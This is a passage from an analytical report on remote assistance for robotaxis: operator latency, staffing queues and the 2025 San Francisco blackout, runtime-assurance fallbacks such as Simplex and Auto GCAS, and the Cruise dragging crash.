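A company that knows its total delay can work out a speed limit by dividing the distance a vehicle may safely travel unseen by that delay. If an operator manoeuvring close to parked cars can accept half a metre and the delay is 0.5 seconds, the limit is 1 m/s, or a little over 2 mph. The calculation should use a delay from when the link is slow rather than the average, because the car keeps moving when the link slows down.

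Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that told Markey it allows operators to drive vehicles remotely on the road. Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a vehicle out of a compromising position. An operator can take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and the vehicle then limits its speed to 10 mph. Tesla also checks the quality of the connection before it accepts any commands. But it gave Markey no latency figures, so an outsider can't judge whether 10 mph is slow enough for the delay in its connection.

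By late 2026, Tesla had reported to NHTSA five collisions in which a remote operator was driving:

| When and where | What the vehicle hit | Approximate speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump, after entering a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
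| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

A safety monitor was in the car during the first two collisions (Engadget, *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*). The vehicle in Houston had stopped on a dead-end road and needed help getting out (Electrek, *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, 2026). The two August collisions caused only property damage (UA.News, *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*).

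All five incidents happened below Tesla's 10 mph limit, which may well have kept them minor but did not prevent them. Delay alone is a poor explanation for the slowest ones. At 0.4 mph a car moves only 9 centimetres in half a second, so the Dallas operator, who was steering between a concrete mixer and the SUV, may have been unable to judge the gap on a screen. At 9 mph a car moves two metres in the same time, so delay could have contributed. The published accounts do not give the cause in either case.

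*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts the same five among 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes reported since July 2025. For two of the five, Tesla did not list a remote operator in the driver field, so a search of that field alone would miss those two. According to the newsletter, none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote operator driving. This is expected, since neither company drives its vehicles remotely, and it does not rule out that their agents' advice contributed to a crash.

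Five collisions would be alarming in 50 remote drives and much less so in 50,000. Tesla has not published the number.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

None of the other six companies would say how often its operators intervene either. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, makes this its first finding. The companies did provide some figures for latency:

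| Company | One-way latency |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from the Philippines |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to agent, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that such a wide range exposes serious risks, citing a 2019 experiment by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. According to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, the experiment found that 300 ms clearly impaired driving in complex manoeuvres but often had little effect in simple or slow ones. The senator's office acknowledges that neither research nor a federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. Latency figures would therefore be most useful for Tesla, but the company did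 not supply any.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, which adds 100 ms of network delay. That is small compared with the seconds an agent takes to answer. The agents' knowledge of American roads could matter more. They must hold a local driving licence, not an American one, although Waymo says it trains them in the road rules of the places its cars serve.

The companies gave several reasons for withholding the frequency of interventions. Waymo called it a trade secret and said that the raw number of requests is not very informative, since its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers. May Mobility wrote in its letter that companies count interventions differently, so comparing their figures could mislead. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026, but these percentages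 don't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

Waymo's point about raw requests is fair, but it does not apply to another figure Markey asked for, the share of sessions that changed the vehicle's driving plan. Combined with a count of wrong answers, that figure would show how reliable remote advice is. Without this information, the public learns about mistakes one at a time, usually because a camera or an investigator recorded them.

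### The Austin school bus

The best-documented mistake is the wrong answer about the Austin school bus on 12 January 2026. The NTSB reconstructed the incident partly from video, and the bus carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. The incident happened at about 7:55 a.m. on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and a 35 mph limit. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

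The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the remote agent in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals, and a fourth car went by before the agent replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, and the car behind followed.

Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. The NTSB's account does not mention latency, and a short delay is an unlikely explanation because the car was standing still and the stop arms were still out when it drove away. Even a picture a few seconds old would probably have shown much the same scene. There is still no public evidence of why the agent answered wrongly.

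The case also shows the limit of the companies' assurance that their cars reject bad advice. A car can refuse a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but here the question was about something the system was uncertain of, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer. The wrong "No" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have made an empty car wait briefly. A designer could reasonably require more evidence for "No", such as a second agent's agreement.

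These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January 2026 that the inquiry could take 12 to 14 months. The NTSB is also examining similar incidents in Austin, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

Waymo finished updating the affected cars' software on 17 November 2025, almost two months before the January incident. NHTSA says that most of the school-bus incidents it identified happened after that date, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The regulator is still assessing whether the update was adequate, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Better recognition of buses would not by itself prevent an error like the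 agent's on Oltorf Street.

In November 2025, the school district had asked Waymo not to operate while school buses were running, a simpler safeguard that would not have depended on a video link or a remote operator's answer. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused.

### Lost and jammed links

All the remote arrangements described so far stop working when the link does. The companies say that their cars can then pull over or come to a safe stop without help. An ordinary dropout ends sooner or later, but an attacker can keep a link down by jamming it, which means drowning the signal in radio noise. Encryption can stop an outsider from reading or forging commands, but it can't prevent jamming. An intruder could also take over remote driving controls, a danger Aurora avoids by leaving them out.

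In the war in Ukraine, both sides have jammed the radio links that pilots use to steer small attack drones. One response has been to fly the drone on a long fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control but limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Another is for the pilot to select a target and onboard software to follow it over the last stretch, even if the link fails.

Onboard guidance moves the human decision earlier. A pilot with a working link can break off the attack if a civilian appears, but once the link is lost, the attack continues unless the software recognises the civilian. An enemy can use jamming to disable a weapon that needs approval before it fires, but a weapon that fires unless someone vetoes it will keep working when jamming blocks the veto. A military that expects jamming therefore has a strong incentive to stop requiring approval, even if it would prefer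 to keep a person in the loop.

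## How many systems one operator can oversee

Even with a perfect link, a vehicle gets no help while its operator is busy with another vehicle. Companies share operators among vehicles because giving each car its own operator would save little compared with employing drivers. How many vehicles one operator can oversee depends on how often they need help, how long each case takes, and whether many need help at once.

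### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. The formula is:

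fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention takes up a tenth of an operator's time, so one operator could in theory run ten.

Olsen and Goodrich point out that a higher neglect time is not always an improvement. Engineers can raise it by slowing the robot down, which makes the robot less useful for most tasks. A more capable robot may also need more complicated instructions, which raises interaction time too. Each interaction also takes longer as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing.

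An operator with ten such robots would also be busy every minute of the shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping the operator's busy time at or below 70% would lower the maximum from ten robots to seven.

Cummings and Mitchell's main criticism of the formula is that it leaves out waiting. A robot may have to wait because the operator is dealing with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Their corrected formula adds both delays to the interaction time:

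fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the robot in the example waits two minutes each time, fan-out falls from ten to four.

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones wait for an operator's attention. They had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones waited an average of 264 seconds because operators had not noticed a problem, compared with 35 seconds because operators were busy with another drone. Including these delays cut the estimated number of drones one person could handle by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software.

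The 36% reduction was for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Putting the operator on the loop therefore saved time but did not remove the problem of noticing when a drone needed attention. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the experiment is stronger evidence that waiting matters than that any one version is best.

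Trust affects fan-out too. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the fewer robots the operator manages in practice. An operator who trusts a robot too little wastes time checking it, and one who trusts it too much returns to it late. In the paper's experiment, both commonly used formulas overestimated fan-out.

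The number of machines one person can oversee depends on what the person has to do. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, for example, one experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones, but only when the job was to check that the aircraft were working properly. That figure did not cover managing their missions and cameras as well.

Waymo's remote agents only answer requests from the cars, so they have less to notice than the drone operators did, and each agent can serve many more vehicles. The main delay is the time a request spends in the queue.

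### A queue of requests

The corrected fan-out formula requires the waiting time as an input, but the waiting time depends on how many machines share the operators. Queueing theory can estimate the wait from the arrival rate (requests per minute), the average handling time and the number of operators.

Suppose 20 operators each handle one request a minute, so that together they can answer 20 a minute. These numbers are assumed, as are the random arrivals and varying handling times behind the first two rows of the table:

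| Requests per minute | Share of operators' time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75% | 2 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 45 seconds |
| 25 | 100% | Keeps growing |

The operators clear 20 requests a minute, so they cope easily with 15. At 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute and reaches 300 after an hour. A car that asks for help at that point waits about 15 minutes. If arrivals then drop to 15 a minute, the operators need another hour to clear the backlog.

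Waits for an operator stay short until the operators are almost fully occupied, then rise very quickly. A company that has always answered within a few seconds may therefore be close to failure, and its average waiting time would not show it.

### When the whole fleet asks at once

Staffing calculations usually assume that vehicles need help independently of one another. This is reasonable when the cause is a double-parked van or an odd arrangement of cones, but not when it is a power cut, which affects hundreds of cars at once.

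Suppose the 15 requests a minute come from a fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which requests help about once every 67 minutes. A power cut then causes 600 of them to request help within the same minute. If the operators answer in order, the last of the 600 waits half an hour. Because ordinary requests keep arriving, the backlog shrinks by only five a minute and takes two hours to clear. The 600 extra requests add less than 3% to the day's total, so a manager who planned staffing from daily averages would hardly notice them.

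Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out how many remote operators a driverless fleet needs when requests arrive in batches. They had in mind a car that foresees trouble and sends many simulated versions of the next few seconds to different operators, but the same mathematics can describe one event that makes many cars ask for help. If all batches are the same size and handling times vary randomly around their average, their approximation becomes:

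operators needed ≈ *n* × (*r* + *z* × √(*r*/2))

Here *n* is the number of requests in a batch, *r* is the average number of batches that arrive during one handling time, and *z* sets the safety margin. A *z* of 3.09 leaves the centre short of operators about 0.1% of the time.

For example, suppose 100 requests arrive each minute and each takes a minute to handle. The standard calculation for single arrivals gives about 131 operators. If the requests arrive in ten batches of ten, the formula gives about 169, although the average workload is the same. Doubling the size of each batch doubles the requirement, while doubling the number of batches to 20 a minute raises it by only about 76%, because a larger centre can smooth out more of the variation. Daw and colleagues conclude that a company that accounts for batches only by raising the average arrival rate will always hire too few people.

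Published estimates for whole cities assume only mild bursts of requests for help. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) estimated in a companion paper, *Beyond safety drivers*, that the New York area would need 103 remote operators at peak times if 10% of its vehicles were driverless. The figure rises only to 122 with "highly bursty" requests. They assumed that a vehicle needs help once every 11,000 miles, based on how often companies' test cars gave up control to a person. Requests for confirmation are probably much more frequent, so the estimate is a poor guide to staffing for a service like Waymo's.

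### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in streets that were already congested.

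*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the state regulator, gives the most detailed account of the effects. It repeats three figures from Waymo. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the outage area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, or nearly two per car. In 96% of these stoppages, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. Some later accounts mistook the number of stoppages for the number of cars.

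The 96% figure is only partly reassuring, because it includes both a car that waited three minutes and one that blocked a street for an hour. Waymo told the regulator how long the stoppages lasted and where they happened, but claimed confidentiality, so the city cannot see those details. The remaining 4% comes to about 64 stoppages. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a Waymo spokesperson said the company's roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and emergency workers had moved two more. The city's records show that emergency workers moved cars in at least four incidents.

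The fire department recorded three incidents in which Waymo cars got in its way:

- **The substation fire.** The first crew arrived at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to spend time moving it so that other crews could get in.
- **The ambulance.** A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
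- **A second fire.** A Waymo car fully blocked Grant Avenue and held up a crew on its way to a building fire. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

The hotline also backed up. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was supposed to let people on the street override a car that was causing harm, but the event that stranded the cars also overwhelmed the people answering it. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times over four hours without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

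Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but reports of problems peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Stopping new trips does not clear cars already stuck. The SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a bus or other public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes.

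The city does not blame Waymo for all the disruption. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars. City staff had more urgent things to do than record every stalled car, so the 42 incidents are probably an undercount. The evidence shows that a shortage of remote help can delay an ambulance even when no car has crashed, but it does not establish how much worse the cars made the evening overall.

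### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Markey that it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. That is one agent for about 43 cars. If each request took an agent a minute and agents were busy no more than 70% of the time, each car could ask for help about once an hour, which seems workable on an ordinary day.

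Seventy agents would not be enough for a blackout. If 829 cars each sent one request at the same moment, and all 70 agents stopped other work to answer, each agent would have about 12 requests. At a minute each, the last car would wait about 12 minutes, and many cars would need help again at the next junction without working signals. This is only an illustration, because the February figure does not show how many agents were working on the night of the blackout or how long they took over each request.

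City supervisors tried to find out more at a hearing on 2 March 2026. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said the company could add agents as demand rose. But its representatives would not give the ratio of remote operators to cars or say when it would have more capacity, according to a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA). They also could not say how many extra staff Waymo had hired for surges. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can repeat the queue calculation for the next blackout.

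### Later mass stoppages

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), a screen in one car displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came and the passenger eventually got out alone. Fortune (2026) reported that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

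The Wuhan cars failed for a different reason from those in San Francisco, but in both cities there was too little help for them. Remote advice is of little use to a car whose driving system has broken down, so the company needs people who can go to it. A remote agent who takes a minute per car can handle 60 an hour, but a crew that spends half an hour on each can handle only two. 100 stranded cars would therefore keep 25 crews busy for two hours.

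Waymo had a similar shortage on 4 July 2026. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that cars stuck in the city's holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked streets for hours. Remote agents cannot move a car with a flat battery.

On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars blocked flooded streets (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The disruption seems to have been much smaller than the one during the blackout, though no count of the stranded cars is public.

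### Ways to prevent a backlog

Waymo responded to the blackout mainly by reducing the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. Now it can tell the whole fleet at once that the power is out. Jain said that cars at dark traffic lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

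Sending one instruction to every car is probably the most effective remedy for the problem that occurred. In the queue example, cutting requests from 25 to 15 a minute prevents the backlog without adding operators. It also replaces hundreds of decisions with one, which a person can take time to get right. But a mistaken instruction would affect every car, and removing a check is safe only if the check rarely caught anything. Waymo could show whether that is the case by publishing how often agents told a car not to cross a dark junction.

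Instructions prepared for one kind of emergency also do little to help with the next. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May 2026 to update how they handle flooded roads, but some of them still ran into trouble in the November storm.

Triage means answering the most urgent requests first, and Waymo told the March hearing that it had created such a system. If 300 cars are waiting and ten are blocking ambulances, 20 operators can start on those ten within about a minute, and the other cars wait only about half a minute longer. Triage is cheap and would have helped most with the worst incidents in San Francisco. But it does not shorten the queue, and it depends on knowing which cars are in the way. The ambulance crew often knows first, so triage has to include a hotline that someone answers. A California law gave companies until July 2026 to let emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds.

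Spare staff can deal with emergencies that nobody foresaw. Missy Cummings, who led the drone experiment, called after the blackout for federal rules that require backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But the company in the example would need 135 operators instead of 20 to answer the burst of 600 requests within five minutes, along with the ordinary ones, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. A company could train other employees to help in an emergency, but they would need time to log in and would have little recent practice. Sharing operators between cities helps if only one city has a problem, but not if a software fault stops cars everywhere.

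A limit on fleet size works from the other side, by capping how many cars can ask at once. If every car that an event reaches sends one request, then:

largest fleet one event can reach = operators × longest acceptable wait / handling time

If each request takes one minute, 20 operators can handle requests from 100 cars within a five-minute limit. Seventy operators can handle 350, well below the 829 cars in San Francisco that night. A company could still run a larger fleet if it spread the cars over places that are unlikely to lose power together.

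After the Wuhan failure, China stopped all companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). San Francisco has asked the state for a milder measure that would require companies to test emergency plans and update them as their fleets grow. A burst of requests can grow with the fleet, so a plan that worked for 800 cars may not work for 3,000.

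A company can also shrink its fleet for a few hours. Waymo said it had tracked the November storm and taken cars off the road before it paused the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). That costs much less than a permanent limit, but it needs a forecast. A substation fire can't be forecast, so a company needs enough operators for the cars it runs on an ordinary afternoon to handle a blackout.

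## Automatic fallback and who has the last word

Even with plenty of operators, a company needs the machine's automatic fallback to protect people during the seconds before anyone can respond. The fallback can be wrong, so designers have to settle in advance who may overrule it.

### A complex controller, a monitor and a backup

Engineers often cannot prove in advance that a complex controller, such as a neural network, will always behave safely. Runtime assurance gets around this by having simpler software check the controller while it runs. The best-known design, called Simplex, dates from the 1990s and has three parts:

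- **The complex controller** does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe.
- **The backup controller** does less, but engineers have verified what it does.
- **The monitor** decides which of the two controls the machine.

A state is safe only if the backup can still prevent harm from there, so the monitor has to look ahead as well as check whether the machine is in trouble now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. The car has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. *Certified Control* (2021) calls the set of safe states the recovery region, and the backup has to take over at its boundary.

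Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 m/s and its backup can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The complex controller proposes to continue at 20 m/s.
2. The monitor predicts that the car will be 2 metres closer to the wall at the next check.
3. It calculates whether the backup could still stop the car from there.
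4. If so, it lets the command through. If not, the backup brakes now.

The command goes through at 43 metres because the car will still have 41 metres left, but the backup takes over at 41 metres. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 3 metres, the backup has to take over 3 metres earlier.

The monitor does not depend on the complex controller's reasoning, so engineers can replace that controller without verifying the monitor again. They also have to decide when the backup returns control. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. The backup can instead keep control until a further condition is met, such as a person's approval.

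The standards body ASTM sets out this approach for aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), as an alternative to assuring a complex function at the design stage. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the standard. The standard adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor relies on them. For every situation in which the complex function may operate, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, engineers have to build it or prohibit operation in that situation. The monitor and the recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the complex function's task would demand. Engineers therefore still have to prove safety, but for simpler software.

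### How the monitor fails

A monitor needs accurate information about where the machine is, where the hazard is, what the backup can achieve at that moment, and whether its own data are sound. An error in any of these can make it fail. If the road in the example is wet and the brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop. A monitor that uses the dry-road braking figure will start braking about 40 metres from the wall, and the car will hit it at about 50 km/h.

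*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup both run correctly in every control cycle, and that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three share a computer and it crashes, the protection fails along with the controller.

A shared sensor causes a similar problem, because a camera that misses a pedestrian can mislead both the controller and the monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating a component does not remove design faults the copies share, and that such faults are common in software that learns from data. Using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces the risk.

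*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that each system also needs its own switching rule. This rule is fairly easy to write when the hazard is a wall or the ground, but much harder when the hazard is a car misreading a school bus, because a monitor that could reliably recognise the mistake would need much of the ability the car lacked.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

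The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies this design to a human pilot, who takes the place of the complex controller. The backup is a single recovery manoeuvre. The computer constantly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When that path touches the terrain profile, which includes a safety buffer, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, according to the Air Force Reserve Command.

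In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognised the danger and acted in time, but his orders had no effect because the only person who could carry them out was unconscious.

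The system waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground from various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. An automatic recovery inside that limit does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. A pilot who has not done so is probably unaware of the danger or unable to react.

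Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order proved critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off, leaving them unprotected. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed. A pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually, choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying, or turn the system off. A conscious pilot therefore has the last word, but the system still recovers the aircraft if the pilot is unconscious.

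Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths, but they come from a laboratory that helped develop it.

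Whether an incident counts as a save is partly a matter of judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents involving F-22s, which carry a different version of Auto GCAS. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin was sure of only one. Some pilots also recover without the system. In December 2025, a Taiwanese pilot passed out and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before calls from another pilot woke him, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). His F-16 did not have Auto GCAS. If it had, and the system had acted just before he woke, the recovery would probably have been counted as a save.

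Taiwan lost another F-16 the following month. The pilot had reported a mission computer fault that stopped him from seeing his flight path or altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. This aircraft also lacked Auto GCAS, but a former instructor told NOWnews that the system could not have worked if the mission computer had failed, because it gets its data from that computer.

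The US Navy is also about to install Auto GCAS on its F/A-18E/F and EA-18 jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Civil aircraft have a more ambitious fallback, Autoland, which can land the aircraft by itself. It made its first real emergency landing in Colorado after the pilots reported losing cabin pressure, according to AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026).

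### The minimal risk condition

A fallback needs a state that the machine can safely stay in. An aeroplane can circle for a while and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit, but a road vehicle usually has to stop. A minimal risk condition is the stable, usually stopped state that an automated vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot complete its trip.

The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the standard defining it, SAE J3016, requires only a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that makes the risk as low as possible. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. A car that stops undamaged outside a burning building can still block the fire engine.

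Designers therefore try to match the stop to what the car can still do. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, had several levels of fallback. A car with reduced performance was supposed to pull over. A car that had partly lost its main driving system slowed gradually while steering away from high-risk places such as intersections, and one that had lost the system entirely stopped quickly in its lane.

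In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard of safety. Smith was writing about the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo cars appeared to stop in intersections and live lanes. On the SAE scale, a level 3 system may depend on a person to take over when prompted, while a level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Smith reasons that a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely, or reaches such a condition, while it waits for remote help. If it pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the right classification, because the car depends on a person to resolve the situation.

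Waymo could answer that a stationary car is stable and stopped, which may be all the current definition requires, but that answer mostly supports Smith's case for a floor. Smith does not claim to know what Waymo's software does while it waits, so his conclusion is conditional. It also does not follow that the cars should have kept driving through dark junctions. A company that claims level 4 needs a fallback that works when its remote staff are busy, and in a city the car may have to leave the lane before it stops.

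### The Cruise crash

Pulling over can be the wrong choice too. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. A technical analysis by the consulting firm Exponent, included in a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released, gives the sequence:

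| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car detected a collision but wrongly placed it on its side |
| 1.78 | It came to a stop with the woman underneath |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | It detected that its wheels were turning inconsistently and began to stop |
| 8.8 | It came to rest about 20 feet further on |

The car reached 7.7 mph during this second movement. Its software had two possible responses to the collision, an emergency stop and a less drastic pullover to the outermost lane. The software selected the pullover because it classified the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

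Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. It had stood still for only a twentieth of a second, so nobody could have told it to stay stopped. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after it detects a collision. The car dragged a person along the road when it moved, whereas waiting would have blocked a lane briefly. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

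In runtime assurance terms, the backup caused the additional harm. Hobbs and colleagues describe a safeguard against this, an interlock monitor that blocks a recovery manoeuvre when it would be dangerous. Here the interlock would have been a rule against moving after a collision until the car, or a person, had accounted for everyone nearby.

Cruise paid for the investigation and redacted parts of the technical analysis, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company favourably. They still contain damaging findings, including that Cruise did not point out in its first meetings with regulators that the car had dragged the woman. California suspended the company's driverless permit that month, and Cruise recalled 950 cars.

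### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

A person and an automatic safeguard can also conflict when both are working properly. Smith raises the possibility of a robotaxi rejecting everything its remote assistants suggest. Aircraft designers have dealt with such conflicts for decades through flight-envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within limits such as those on speed, bank angle and the angle of its wings to the air.

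Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, the computers of an A320 will not let the pilot stall the aircraft or bank it beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. The Boeing 777 has soft limits, which make the controls heavier but let the pilot exceed them by pulling hard enough. Hard limits protect a frightened pilot from overreacting, while soft limits let the pilot go further if the computer is wrong or if that is the only way to avoid hitting a mountain.

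A hard limit is only as reliable as the data it uses. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice off Western Australia because its computers mishandled false readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The captain pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. More than 100 people were injured. Such faults are rare, and both manufacturers' designs have long safety records, so the incident does not show that soft limits are safer overall.

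### Conflicting instructions at Überlingen

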